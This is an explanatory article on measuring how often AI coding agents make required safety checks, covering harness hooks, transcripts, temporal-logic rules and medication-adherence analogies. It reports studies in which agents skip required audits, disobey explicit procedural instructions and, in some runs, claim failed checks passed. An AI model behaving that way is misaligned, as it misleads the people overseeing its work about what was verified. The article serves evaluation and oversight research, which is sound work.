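# Measuring whether AI coding agents make the safety checks they are required to make

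## What is a required check, and what records does a coding agent leave?

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is an AI model that edits files and runs commands through tools to complete a software task. The people who deploy an agent often also require it to make checks, such as scanning new code for security flaws, comparing each page with its design, or running the tests before stopping. The finished program may work even if the agent skipped these checks, so finding out whether it made them means comparing records of the checks with records of the work. Those records are often in different places. A scanning service may log every scan while the code is stored in a repository on another machine, with nothing to link a given scan to a given change. Medical researchers have argued over a similar problem for more than 40 years, because patients take most of their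 tablets at home, unobserved.

### The agent loop

The model only produces text. A surrounding program, the harness, gives it tools, carries out its requests and controls what text it receives. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, the standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final reply or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If it requests a call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat for hundreds of calls, until the model returns a final reply with no tool call. That reply is separate from the code, so reading it alone does not show the work the agent did.

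Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The model first calls a tool to run the tests, and three fail. It then calls tools to read the file and its tests. In its next response, it calls tools to make an edit and run the tests again, and they pass. Its last message reports that it has fixed the bug and that all three tests pass.

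That session took four turns by Anthropic's count, because "turn" on that page means one round trip between model and tools. Bolin uses "turn" for everything from a user's message to the agent's final reply, so the same session would be one turn. Anthropic's own reference list of hook events also uses the longer meaning. A rule that requires a scan every turn could therefore mean one scan or four. The longer meaning is safer for a written rule, and a single round trip can be called a "step".

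An edit is any change the agent makes to a file, whether with the harness's editing tool or a shell command. A commit is a snapshot of the project that version-control software such as Git stores along with its time and author. A subagent is an agent that the first agent starts to do part of the job. A hook is a script that the harness runs at a set point, such as after a tool call or when the agent tries to stop.

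The model can follow a checking rule only while the rule is in the text it receives, and that text has a maximum length. When a long session nears the limit, the harness replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* warns that detailed instructions from early in the session may disappear, and advises users to put lasting rules in a project file instead. So an agent that stops checking halfway through a long job may have lost the rule rather than ignored it.

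### Three required checks

A required check is a check that someone has told the agent to make at stated points. A check opportunity is any event after which the agent must make one.

The security company Snyk publishes a directive that requires agents to always run its scanning tool on newly generated code. A sample instruction in Computer Weekly's *Self-service tools*, a trade-press column about Snyk, is stricter. It requires the agent to scan after modifying and saving any file, fix any problems found, and scan again to confirm the fixes. An agent that deletes one line from an old file must therefore scan under the column's instruction but arguably not under Snyk's directive, so the number of check opportunities depends on which wording is used.

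The second example is a self-audit of each page. In *VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents build whole applications from design files. For every page of a web application, the agent is instructed to reread the written description, go through the file that lists the page's elements, reopen the picture of the page, and search the code for each named element. These four actions make up one check, and an agent might do only two of them. The ten web applications average 12.6 pages, so a typical run contains about a dozen opportunities to make the check. These opportunities are harder to locate than edits because the log records the time of each edit but not the moment when a page is finished.

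The same instructions end by requiring a test run. Before declaring the job done, the agent must start the application from scratch, log in with a prepared account, visit every page and work through five further items. Each run has one opportunity for this check.

All three are instructions about method. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) distinguishes what an AI system achieves from how it goes about it, and argues that existing benchmarks measure only what it achieves. An agent can earn full marks even if it reads files with a batch tool when the user asked for another method. Code quality is likewise poor evidence of whether an agent ran its required checks, because an agent can skip every scan and still write sound code, or scan after every edit and still leave a flaw that the scanner does not detect.

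### Checks the agent chooses and checks the harness runs

A written rule relies on the agent to request the right tool at the right moment. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* presents hooks as a way to make certain actions happen every time without depending on the model to choose them. Snyk recommends using hooks for enforcement where the product supports them, alongside written rules.

Anthropic offers a security plugin that works this way after each file edit, at the end of each turn, and at each commit or push (a push sends commits to a shared repository). According to Anthropic's *Security guidance*, the check after an edit is a plain text match that uses no model, while the later reviews use a separate model call. None of them blocks a write or a commit. The findings go back to the working agent as instructions, so the harness guarantees that the inspection happens, but the repair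 still depends on the agent.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares four places for a check: in the initial instructions, in a reminder during the work, at a completion gate, and with a separate critic that inspects the result before acceptance. A completion gate is a step in the harness that reopens or blocks the work when the agent tries to finish. The end-of-turn hook described in GitHub's *CLI hooks reference* for the Copilot agent can act as one by forcing the agent to continue. The agent does its own checking in all of these arrangements except the last, where the critic does it.

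A compliance rate measures an agent's conduct only for checks that the agent starts. If a hook launches a scan after every edit, a rate of 100% reflects the harness's configuration, and counting those scans with the agent's own overstates the agent's compliance. For checks that the harness runs, evaluators need to establish whether the hook fired, because it may not have. According to OpenAI's *Hooks*, Codex hooks intercept only simple shell commands so far, and Codex skips any new or altered hook until the user approves it, unless an administrator manages the hook. In Claude Code, a hook attached to the editing tools does not run when a shell command rewrites the file.

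### Five kinds of record

The auth.ts session would leave a different trace in each of the records that an investigator might consult.

The agent's final message is the model's own report of its work. In this session, the model mentions the repair and the passing tests but leaves out the earlier failing run. The final message is the easiest record to collect and the least constrained, since the model can report a check that never happened. For this reason, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) compares final messages with command logs and counts the runs in which the model claims that tests passed without having run any.

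The harness writes the transcript as the agent works. Claude Code saves every message, tool use and result to a text file on the user's computer. Codex gives each tool call and its output the same identifier, so an investigator can match them. In the auth.ts example, the transcript would show two test runs, two file reads and one edit, in order. Work delegated to a subagent is harder to trace because the subagent's tool calls stay out of the main agent's conversation, which receives only a summary. Codex hooks that run inside a subagent also carry the parent's session number, so a log sorted by session mixes the two agents' records. OpenAI warns that the transcript format may change, which can break a script that counts calls.

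The checking tool, or the company that runs it, keeps its own log, in which each recorded request is a check call. If the test runner in the example kept such a log, it would show two runs but not the edit between them. The first run came before the edit and cannot count as a check of it, but the log alone does not show this. A missed check leaves no entry, so the log cannot reveal it either. Evidence that the tool was installed is weaker still. Snyk's *Claude Code guide* notes that the installer's verification command does not confirm that a scan completed.

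Git adds to the version history only when someone commits. Nobody did in the auth.ts session, so the history would show nothing from it. When an agent does commit, the history shows which files changed and when, but it combines all the edits between two commits into one difference and omits commands that change no tracked file. Version control also gives each recorded state of the code an exact identifier, which other records often lack. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, stores these identifiers with the command results because a test result from an earlier version may not hold for the code the agent delivers.

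Operating-system records come from the kernel, the core of the system, or from monitoring software attached to it. CNCF, a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, explains why they are needed in its description of Prempti, a tool that intercepts each tool call as the agent declares it. If an agent compiles a program and runs it, Prempti logs those two commands but not what the program then does. Kernel-level monitoring can show the files the program writes and the connections it opens. It does not show why the program ran, so someone must still work out which processes were required checks. If the check happens on a vendor's server, the local machine may show little beyond a network connection.

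Calculating how often an agent makes a required check takes two of these records. The check log, usually kept by the checking tool, gives the number of checks made. The work log gives the number of times a check was required, and the investigator has to choose which record to use for this. If the rule is one test run per edit, the auth.ts transcript shows one occasion for a check, while the Git history shows none. Some work may not appear in any log.

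### The comparison with medicine

Medication adherence is the degree to which a patient takes a medicine as agreed with the prescriber. *Medication Adherence Measurement in Chronic Diseases* (Dunbar-Jacob and Zhao, 2025) reviewed 314 recent studies of adherence. Of these, 225 used questionnaires, 69 used pharmacy data, 19 used electronic monitors (typically bottle caps that record the time of each opening) and four used biological tests. The result can depend on which record is used. In one study, adherence was 97.8% when measured by pharmacy refills and 42.7% when measured by electronic monitors.

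| Medicine | Coding agent | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Prescription | Rule that demands the check | Whether the patient or agent follows it |
| Dose | Required check | Whether it took place, and on time |
| Bottle opening | Check call | Whether the patient swallowed the tablet; whether the check finished |
| Pharmacy record | Work log | What the patient did with the tablets; which work the agent checked |
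| Drug level in blood or urine | Proof that the check ran, such as a result for that exact code | When the patient took each dose; whether the agent acted on the result |

The pharmacy row is the weakest analogy. A prescription fixes the number of doses in advance, and the pharmacy record shows whether the patient had enough tablets to take them. The number of scans required of an agent isn't known until the work is over, because it depends on the agent's own edits. For example, an agent that makes one large edit instead of ten small ones has to run only one scan instead of ten.

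In *Improving antiretroviral therapy adherence in resource‐limited settings at scale*, a review of HIV treatment, Haberer, Sabin and colleagues (2017) divide adherence into taking the first dose, taking doses as prescribed, and continuing without long gaps. The same division fits coding agents well. One agent may never call the scanner, another may call it at the wrong moments, and a third may start correctly and stop after an hour. Haberer and colleagues also point out that a bottle opening is only a proxy for a swallowed dose, since a patient may take out several tablets at once for later. Similarly, an agent can bunch its check calls together.

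Researchers can often record an agent's run in full and then repeat it, whereas they can't have a patient repeat the same month under the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues started every trial in a fresh sandbox, an isolated machine with the same files and tools, and planned three trials for each combination of model and coding task. Repetition helps to distinguish an agent that always omits a check from one that sometimes does. It is harder to arrange on a developer's own computer, where the code keeps changing and the user interrupts.

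The other difference is that many copies of one agent share the same habits. *Low-Cost Assays* tested 14 combinations of model and harness in situations where a user insists on something that the project's documentation contradicts. In six replies each, Claude Code and three other configurations never silently accepted the false claim, while Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so all six times. Six replies is a small sample, but the difference is large. Checking habits also vary between agents. Guo and colleagues found that the next action after an edit was a verification in 37.2% of cases under Codex, 9.5% under Claude Code and 7.5% under Cursor, another coding harness. The rate also differed between models within Codex.

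A thousand sessions of one agent are therefore more like a thousand observations of one patient than observations of a thousand patients. They can give a very precise estimate of that agent's rate and still leave the next agent's rate unknown. Even an update to the same agent may change its rate. In the *VISTA* tests, the average score of the same model, Sonnet 4.6, rose across four successive versions of the Claude Code harness.

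## What exactly counts as compliance?

Suppose an agent makes 20 edits under the rule "check after each edit, before the next". It runs a check after each of the first five edits, makes the other 15 without checking, and then calls the checking tool 13 times in a row. It has made 18 check calls for 20 edits, so the raw call ratio (check calls divided by check opportunities) is 18/20, or 90%. But only edits 1 to 5 and edit 20, which had no edit after it, were checked on time, so the timely rate is 6/20, or 30%. Under a rule that required only a check of the finished code, the agent would have complied fully.

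All three figures are correct for the same session. A compliance rate is meaningful only once the person reporting it has specified five things: the rule, which events count as opportunities for a check, the window in which a check is on time, the unit (edit, commit or session), and how to count calls that the rule did not require.

### Rule, opportunity, window and unit

The number of opportunities depends on which edits the rule covers. Suppose edits 17 to 20 changed only a page of documentation. A rule about code then has 16 opportunities instead of 20. The agent still met six of them, because edit 16 is now the last change to the code and a check followed it. The timely rate rises to 38%. The raw call ratio becomes 18/16, or 113%, which is impossible for a true share of opportunities.

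Exceptions also change the denominator. In *Implications for medication safety and adherence in dermato‐oncology*, cancer patients pressed a button each time they took their medicine. Staff had advised them to take a break from it during a fever, so the researchers did not treat those breaks as non-adherence. They counted any other gap without a documented cause as an omitted dose. By the same reasoning, if a record showed that the user had told the agent to skip the checks after edits 6 to 10, those five edits would be removed from the denominator and the timely rate would be 6/15, or 40%. Without that record, the five edits would still count.

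The window in the example closes at the next edit, but a rule could set a time limit instead. Suppose the agent makes one edit a minute and starts its last 13 calls half a minute after edit 20. With a five-minute window, edits 16 to 20 are all checked in time, and the rate is 10/20. Whether the delay is acceptable depends on the purpose of the check. A scan after edit 20 may find a flaw from edit 16, but by then the agent has made four more edits on top of it.

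Suppose, finally, that the agent committed its work four times: after the check on edit 5, after edit 10, after edit 15, and after the last calls. At two of those commits, the agent had run a check since its latest edit. If the unit is the session, the agent gets only one result, a pass or a fail.

| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All calls, divided by all edits | 18/20 | 90% |
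| Edits with a check before the next edit | 6/20 | 30% |
| Edits with a check within five minutes | 10/20 | 50% |
| Commits with a check since the latest edit | 2/4 | 50% |
| Sessions in which every edit had a timely check | 0/1 | 0% |
| Sessions that ended with a check of the finished code | 1/1 | 100% |

### A malaria treatment under five definitions

Compliance figures from real data can vary as widely. Twagirumukiza, Kayumba and colleagues (2010), in *Evaluation of medication adherence methods in the treatment of malaria*, followed 56 children under five at a Rwandan hospital through a seven-day course of quinine. Nurses gave the first 10 doses in hospital, and parents or guardians gave the other 11 at home. Adherence was 100% by pill count, because no family returned any capsules, and also 100% by the parents' reports. Neither the nurses nor the parents knew that a microchip in each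 pill-box lid recorded every opening. According to these records, which were usable for 54 children, the children received 90.5% of their doses on average.

The researchers then applied five definitions of adherence to the box records. When a child had to take at least 70% of the doses, 83.3% of the children counted as adherent. The figure fell to 77.8% with a threshold of 80%, and to 42.6% with a threshold of 90%. The other two definitions kept the 80% threshold but added a time limit. The figure was 59.3% when doses had to be taken within two hours of the due time, and 33.3% when they had to be taken within one hour.

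The box records can also be wrong, because opening a box doesn't prove that someone took the dose. Errors in any of the three methods could explain why the pill count gave 100% and the boxes gave 83.3%. But the difference between 83.3% and 33.3% comes entirely from the definitions, because both figures come from the same records.

The compliance rate also depends on the unit being counted. On average, the children received more than 90% of their doses, but fewer than half of them received at least 90%. Similarly, an agent that makes 90% of its required checks may not be compliant in 90% of its sessions.

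A narrow time window can also count careful people as noncompliant. The nurses gave 99.3% of the hospital doses, but only 72.2% of the children met the one-hour definition during their hospital stay. An evaluator could apply the same window to a developer known to be diligent before treating a low rate of timely checks as neglect.

### Checks that the rule did not require

At each step of a session, a check is either needed or not, and the agent either makes it or doesn't, which gives four possible outcomes. *Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026) classifies tool calls in general the same way: correct tool use, a missed call, an unnecessary call, and a correct decision to use no tool. Under the strict rule, the 20-edit session divides as follows.

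| | Agent made a check | Agent made no check |
|---|---|---|
| Check needed | 6 | 14 |
| Check not needed | 12 | Depends on which other steps count |

Of the last 13 calls, one was for edit 20. The other 12 came too late for edits 6 to 19, so the strict rule treats them as unneeded, although they may still deserve some credit as late checks. Some repeated calls are needed. For example, the sample instruction in Computer Weekly requires a second scan after the agent fixes a problem.

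The bottom right cell can distort a rate badly. Suppose the agent also read 30 files that required no check, and made none. An evaluator who counts all correct decisions would get (6 + 30)/62, or 58%. With 300 such files, the result would be 306/332, or 92%, even though the agent missed the same 14 checks. A compliance rate should therefore use only the top row, which gives 6/20, or 30%.

Leaving out the bottom row lets an agent score 100% by calling the scanner after every step, needed or not. The number of unneeded calls therefore belongs beside the rate. The share of calls that met a need, here 6/18, or 33%, is also useful. Researchers who study business processes make a similar distinction. *Measuring Rule-based LTLf Process Specifications* (2023) gives an example of a rule with a confidence of 1.00 on a nine-event log, meaning that the rule held every time it applied. Its recall is only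 0.33, because the condition it required was also present at six events where the rule did not apply.

### The rule as a formula

"After" and "before" can be ambiguous, and temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, removes some of this ambiguity. *Evaluating Implicit Regulatory Compliance in LLM Tool Invocation via Logic-Guided Synthesis* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses temporal logic to test whether language models follow financial, health and smart-home regulations when they write programs that call tools. Its system, LogiSafetyGen, turns each regulation into one of two types of formula. A program then compares the formulas with the recorded sequence of calls.

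One type forbids an action until a check has happened. For a rule about commits it would read:

¬((¬check) U commit)

The sign ¬ means "not" and U means "until". The inner part describes a session with no check until a commit occurs, and the outer ¬ forbids such a session. This rule is weak for repeated work. In the 20-edit session, the check after edit 1 satisfies it for every later commit, including those after edits 10 and 15.

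The other type requires an event to have a later consequence:

□(edit → ◇check)

Here □ means "at every point", the arrow means "if … then", and ◇ means "now or at some later point". The formula requires every edit to have a check somewhere after it. The 20-edit session passes because its last 13 calls come after all the edits. The formula is true whenever a check follows the last edit, so for a whole session it is equivalent to requiring a check of the finished code.

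The strict rule needs a different formula. Burattin, Maggi and Sperduti (2015), in *Conformance Checking Based on Multi-Perspective Declarative Process Models*, list it under the name "alternate response". With ○ for "at the next event", it reads:

□(edit → ○(¬edit U check))

After each edit, the agent must not edit again until a check occurs. Edit 5 satisfies this rule because the next event is a check. Edit 6 breaks it because the next event is edit 7. Edit 20 satisfies it. A still stricter version, □(edit → ○check), requires the check to be the very next event. An agent that reads a file between the edit and the check would fail that version if the log includes reads, and pass if it doesn't.

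The formula also determines how early anyone can detect a violation. Edit 7 breaks the strict rule at once, so a harness could block it. The rule □(edit → ◇check) remains open while the session runs, because the agent may still make the check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) keeps such an obligation pending and records a failure only when the session ends.

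Song and colleagues' formulas cover the order of calls but not their contents, so an agent could satisfy them by scanning the wrong file after every edit. Translating prose into formulas requires judgement. A language model proposed the formulas, and the researchers kept only the 73.9% that every author accepted.

A formula is also either true or false for a whole session, so under the strict rule the 20-edit session fails rather than scoring 30%. To get a rate, Burattin and colleagues count each event that triggers the rule (an "activation", which corresponds to a check opportunity) as a fulfilment or a violation. The fulfilment ratio here is 6/20. They also point out that a session with no activations satisfies the rule trivially. If 40 of 100 sessions contain no edits and 15 of the other 60 comply, the pass rate is 55% with the empty sessions and 25% without them, and only the lower figure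 describes the agent's conduct.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) computes a graded score in another way. It splits a procedure into several formulas, gives each a weight, and divides the weight of the satisfied formulas by the total. The 20-edit session would score 0% on the strict formula alone, 50% if the evaluator added the finished-code formula at equal weight, and 25% if the strict formula weighed three times as much as the other. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that the weights strongly affect the score and that the logic does not supply them.

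Other measures count only the first time each step happens. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether programming agents follow a four-phase plan: read the code, reproduce the bug, patch it and validate the patch. It measured the share of phases that occur at least once and, separately, whether their first occurrences come in the right order. One agent that tried to reproduce the bug before reading the code scored 100% for presence and 75% for order. These measures suit a plan in which each phase must happen at least once. If the plan were "edit, then check", the 20-edit session would score 100% on both measures after its first check, whatever the agent did next.

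### Starting, keeping up and stopping

Even when the rate is well defined, an agent that scores 30% may have started making checks late, skipped some throughout or given up. Researchers on medication adherence had the same difficulty. Vrijens, De Geest and colleagues (2012) reviewed 146 papers for *A new taxonomy for describing and defining adherence to medications* and found more than ten terms for how patients take medicines, often with differing meanings. When they asked specialists at a European meeting what a reported compliance level of 90% meant, the specialists gave inconsistent answers.

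The taxonomy from Vrijens and colleagues is a more exact version of the three-part division that Haberer and colleagues use for HIV treatment. Initiation is when the patient takes the first dose. Implementation is how closely the patient's actual dosing matches the prescribed dosing, from the first dose to the last. Discontinuation is when the patient omits a dose and takes none afterwards, and persistence is the time between the first dose and the last. Vrijens and colleagues show why these terms are needed with three patients who each took 75% of their doses over three months. One started late and then took the medicine consistently, one missed doses throughout, and one took nearly every dose until stopping early.

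In the 20-edit session, initiation was immediate because the agent made its first check after edit 1. The other measures depend on how the evaluator treats the gap between the checks after edits 5 and 20. Under the definitions above, the agent never discontinued, because it checked again after edit 20, and it persisted to the end with 30% implementation. If an evaluator instead counts an agent as having stopped once it misses more than five checks in a row, this agent had perfect implementation (5/5) until it stopped after edit 5, and it started again at edit 20.

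Medical studies handle such gaps with a grace period. *Adherence to secondary preventive treatment following myocardial infarction*, a study of heart attack patients, counted a patient as having stopped only after 45 days had passed since the previous supply should have run out. A short grace period makes implementation look better because more of the missed doses are counted as coming after the patient stopped, so implementation is misleading unless persistence is reported with it.

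Across many sessions, adherence is persistence multiplied by implementation. *Longitudinal analysis of safety and medication adherence of patients*, a study of people taking the drug fingolimod, defines implementation on a given day as the probability that a patient who has not stopped treatment takes all the doses due that day. Adherence is the same probability calculated over everyone who entered the programme, including those who have stopped. An evaluator can replace days with edits. Suppose that 100 sessions reach edit 10, the agent has not permanently stopped checking in 40 of them, and it makes the check at edit 10 in 30 of those 40. Persistence at edit 10 is then 40%, implementation is 75%, and adherence is 30%.

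Separating the parts can also show where to intervene. *Long-term patterns of adherence to medication therapy*, a Danish study of type 2 diabetes, found that failure to start treatment contributed more to non-adherence than missed doses or early stopping did. An agent that never makes its first check may not have received the rule or the tool, while one that stops checking after edit 5 may need a reminder during the work.

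### Timelines, events, objectives and sources

The taxonomy supplies concepts but no method for calculating adherence. Dima, Allemann and colleagues (2021) note that adherence studies rarely give the working definitions behind their figures, and they offer a framework for writing them, *TEOS* (timelines, events, objectives and sources). Researchers first set out four timelines, each of which has a counterpart for the agent.

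| Timeline in medicine | Counterpart for a coding agent | The 20-edit session |
|---|---|---|
| Prescribing | When the rule was in the text that the model received | Unknown without the full prompts |
| Recommended doses | When a check was due | After each of the 20 edits |
| Dispensing | When the checking tool was available | Unknown without the tool's service records |
| Actual doses | When the agent made a check call | After each of edits 1 to 5, then 13 times after edit 20 |

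The two unknowns could change the explanation for the missed checks. If the harness summarised the conversation after edit 5 and dropped the rule, the agent no longer had the instruction to follow. If the scanner was offline from edit 6 to edit 19, the agent could not have run it for those edits. The timely rate is 30% in either case, but only the full timelines show whether the agent had the chance to comply.

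The key events are the first and last recommended doses and the first and last actual doses. In the session, the first check was due after edit 1 and the last after edit 20, and the agent made both on time. A measure based only on starting and stopping would therefore miss the 14 unchecked edits. A worked example by Dima and colleagues has this limitation. It counts patients as persistent if they started treatment, had no recorded instruction to stop, and reported at least one dose in the tenth week. The researchers assess the quality of implementation separately, with a questionnaire.

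The right definition depends on the team's goal. A team that wants to know whether it delivered scanned code needs to measure only the check after the last edit. A team that wants agents to catch flaws before building on them needs the timely rate, and a team testing a reminder needs to know when agents stop checking.

Dima and colleagues then ask what can be measured from the available sources, and expect researchers to revise their definitions if the data fall short. For this session, a transcript that records edits and calls in order is enough to calculate the 30% figure. The checking tool's own log gives only the number of calls, which is 18.

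## How often do agents make the checks they are told to make?

Current coding agents often skip checks that their instructions require. Guo and colleagues had 14 systems build whole applications from design files and found no sign of the required page-by-page self-audit in 73.0% of runs. Other published rates range from 0% to 97%. Much of that spread arises because researchers gave the agents different instructions and counted different things, so each figure should be reported with its instruction and denominator.

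### A required self-audit on current systems

The 14 systems pair recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6, with harnesses such as Codex, Claude Code and Cursor. Each system attempted every application three times, and no user was present to approve a step or repeat an instruction. For web applications, the prompt told the agent to read each page's design picture, element file and written description before writing the page, and to go back to them for the audit.

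Many agents skipped the reading as well as the audit. In 44.5% of runs the agent never opened a picture, and in 20.9% it never read a file of page elements. The unopened pictures are stronger evidence than the missing audits. A model cannot see a picture until something loads it, so a transcript with no such step strongly suggests that the agent built the application without looking at the design. An audit is harder to detect because an agent that has already read the description may still have it in context, and can compare the page with it without another tool call. Doing so would still break the rule to reread the description and reopen the picture.

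The 73.0% is also a share of runs, whereas the rule applies to pages. Guo and colleagues do not say whether a run lacked the audit if the agent audited no pages, or if it missed at least one. If a run lacked the audit only when the agent audited no pages, and every application had 12 pages, then the agent audited between one and 12 pages in each of the remaining 27.0% of runs, and the share of pages audited was between 2% and 27%. If missing one page was enough, the agent audited all 12 pages in 27.0% of runs and up to 11 in each of the others, and the share was between 27% and 94%.

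The rule differed between platforms. The web prompt requires an audit of each page as part of building it. The Android prompt includes a visual audit of every screen only in its final checklist, and the Android applications average 72 screens. Guo and colleagues quote the web rule but give the 73.0% as a share of all audited runs. If those runs include Android applications, the figure combines runs with two different requirements.

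The agent never opened a picture in 71.1% of Codex runs, compared with 21.8% for Claude Code and Cursor. Codex accepts images, so Guo and colleagues attribute the omission to behaviour rather than ability. It's unclear from this comparison whether the harness or the model is responsible, because Codex ran only OpenAI's models and Claude Code ran only Anthropic's.

Agents were much better at following an instruction about which software to use. In a separate set of runs with GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6, the task named a web framework, and the finished application used it in 88.3% of cases. All the mismatches were GPT-5.5 runs in which the task prescribed Next.js and the evaluators detected React. Next.js is built on React, so some of these may be detection errors.

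Guo and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions about what to build with but skip the required steps for checking the result. The two instructions also differ in how much work they involve, since an agent chooses a framework once, at the start, but must repeat the audit for every page.

Agents also had to fix any failure in the final checks before declaring the job done. Guo and colleagues found incomplete verification in 27.2% of runs. In 8.3% of all runs, a check failed and the agent claimed that it had passed. In one such run, a test script stopped because the computer lacked a download program called wget, but the agent reported in its closing message that the login and page checks had succeeded. The rate would be higher if it counted only runs in which a check failed. For example, if a check failed in half of all runs, the rate would be 16.6%.

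### Checking after edits when no rule requires it

A compliance rate is easier to interpret if we know how often agents make the check without being told to. Zhang and colleagues measured this for seven models from Chinese developers, including Qwen3.8-Max, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The models worked on tasks from Terminal-Bench, a collection of automatically graded command-line jobs. In the baseline runs, the agents received none of the verification instructions or reminders that the study later tested.

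Depending on the model, agents made a recognised check after 6.2% to 13.6% of editing turns, before the next editing turn or the end of the run. A turn is one round trip between the model and its tools. No rule required a check after each edit, so these figures describe voluntary checking, and the remaining 86% to 94% of editing turns were not violations.

They also do not show that the agents delivered untested work. An agent that writes ten files in ten turns and then tests them all together scores 10%, because a check directly follows only the last of the ten edits. The traces that Guo and colleagues collected suggest that late checking is common. Across their harnesses, verification made up at most 2.6% of actions in the first fifth of a run and between 20.0% and 41.6% in the last fifth.

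The result depends partly on which commands researchers count as checks. An agent may run a script to test the code or simply as a step in the job. Zhang and colleagues counted "recognized checking commands", but their appendix on the measurement does not list them, so another team could not reproduce the count exactly.

Second, the main figures leave out checks made in the same turn as the edit, such as the second test run in the auth.ts session. When Zhang and colleagues included these checks, the rate for Qwen3.8-Max rose from 8.7% to 16.5%, which moved it from fifth to first among the seven models. The rate for MiniMax-M2.5 rose only from 13.6% to 13.8%. Zhang and colleagues do not say in the appendix whether a same-turn check had to come after the edit, so the wider count may include tests that ran too early to check it.

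The 37.2% rate for Codex in the first section uses a third window, counting only edits where verification was the next action. Codex may well check more often than the models in the Terminal-Bench study, but these two figures are not enough to show that.

Vercel, the company behind Next.js, found that agents did not use an optional skill in 56% of its test cases. A skill is a package of instructions or reference material that an agent can load when it seems relevant. Because the agents were free to ignore the skill, the 56% is a baseline for optional tools. A team that provides a scanner without requiring its use can expect a figure of this kind, and it would not be a measure of non-compliance.

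### What a direct reminder changes

Zhang and colleagues then had the harness remind the agent to check. The reminder said the agent had made edits since it last ran anything, and told it to run what it had changed and read the output before continuing. In one version, the reminder came after each turn that changed a file and looked like a message from the user. The harness sent at most four reminders per run.

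Agents made a recognised check within two turns after 58% to 72% of these reminders, depending on the model. This is the closest the study comes to a compliance rate, because each reminder is an explicit request. Agents did not necessarily ignore the other 28% to 42%, because the reminder allowed an agent that could not run the code to call it "unverified" instead. Agents also ran a command within two turns after 90% to 97% of the reminders, and some of those commands may have been checks that the researchers' method did not recognise. For Qwen3.8-Max, the figures were 60% for recognised checks and 93% for any command.

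Comparing the 58–72% with the baseline of 6.2–13.6% does not show that reminders made checking five or more times as common, because the two figures have different denominators. The baseline is a share of editing turns, while the later figure is a share of reminders, which stop after the fourth. Suppose a run has 20 editing turns, and the agent makes a check after three of its four reminders and at no other time. Its rate is 75% per reminder and 15% per editing turn. Between 55% and 81% of runs reached the four-reminder cap. The windows for counting a check also differ, because a check two turns after a reminder may come after another edit.

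In another version, the reminder came every third turn after the first edit and was labelled as automated. A recognised check followed 65% to 81% of these reminders, a higher rate than for the after-edit reminder in six of the seven models. The timing may explain the difference, since a reminder after every edit can interrupt an agent halfway through a change. But the apparent sender also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

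Zhang and colleagues also tested a single instruction at the start of the job, which is how most teams state a checking rule. They report success, cost and the length of the work for those runs, but not how often the agents checked. We can't infer this from the reminder figures, because an agent that responds to a message it has just received may still forget a rule it read an hour earlier.

A completion gate has a different limitation, because some runs never reach it. One gate in the study prompted the agent to double-check its work by running it. For six of the models, between 79% and 93% of runs reached that point, but only 50% did for Kimi-K2.7-Code. A run that hits its time limit first never triggers the prompt. Counting that run as a missed final check blames the agent for a check that never became due, although the work is still unchecked.

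### A 0% result and the instruction behind it

*The Compliance Gap* tested whether models read files one at a time or used a tool that processes them in a batch. Six models each received 50 files in ten sessions under the default wording. The share of files read individually was 0% in all 60 sessions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so this result is weak evidence of the rate for current agents.

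The study repeated the test with three other wordings. One invoked the authority of a senior auditor, one mentioned a deadline the next day, and one, called "override", told the model not to read in batches.

| Model | Override | Deadline | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 31% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 70% | 60% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 90% | 100% | 100% |
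| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 30% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 48% | 62% |
| Average | 66% | 75% | 61% |

The 0% shows disobedience only if the default wording required agents to read each file individually. The paper and its appendices do not include the full prompts. The paper describes the task as "read each file individually" but summarises the default wording as "check these files", which an agent could do with a batch tool.

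The results give mixed evidence on whether the default prompt stated the rule. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to follow the procedure in all ten default sessions and then used the batch tool, which suggests that the prompt contained a procedure. But individual reading rose from 0% to 75% when the prompt mentioned a deadline, even though a deadline should make a shortcut more attractive. That increase would be easier to explain if the other wordings stated the rule and the default did not.

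Until someone publishes the prompts, the default result is best treated as a baseline, like the voluntary checking in the Terminal-Bench runs. The default wording also gave 0% in further sessions at different randomness settings and in others on medical, legal and educational material. The behaviour was consistent across these sessions, but we still don't know what the models had been told. The override results are better evidence of non-compliance because the override wording did contain a prohibition. GPT-4o still read none of the files individually and Llama 3.3 read only 10%, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini complied fully.

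Removing the batch tool raised the rate from 0% to an average of 74.7%, with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o-mini at 100% and Llama 3.3 at 24%. Without the tool, a model can only read the files one by one or leave them unread, so the experiment shows whether it read the files, not whether it would obey an instruction about how to read them. The results do suggest that, in practice, removing the shortcut works for some models and not for others. A correction partway through the session also worked, producing full compliance in all 30 sessions that began with the default wording.

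### Rates for different kinds of instruction

The same six models complied far more with some procedures than with others. Their average compliance rate was 97% when they had to record a reason for each decision (an audit trail), 63% when they had to read and report on each file before moving on to the next, and 20% when they had to compare three sources individually before reaching a verdict.

The lowest rate among these further tasks was 4%, for scanning a document for personal information and masking it before analyzing the document. This task most resembles a required security scan, because the model has to run a check before it proceeds. The task also had no batch tool, so the model cannot have skipped the check to use a faster method.

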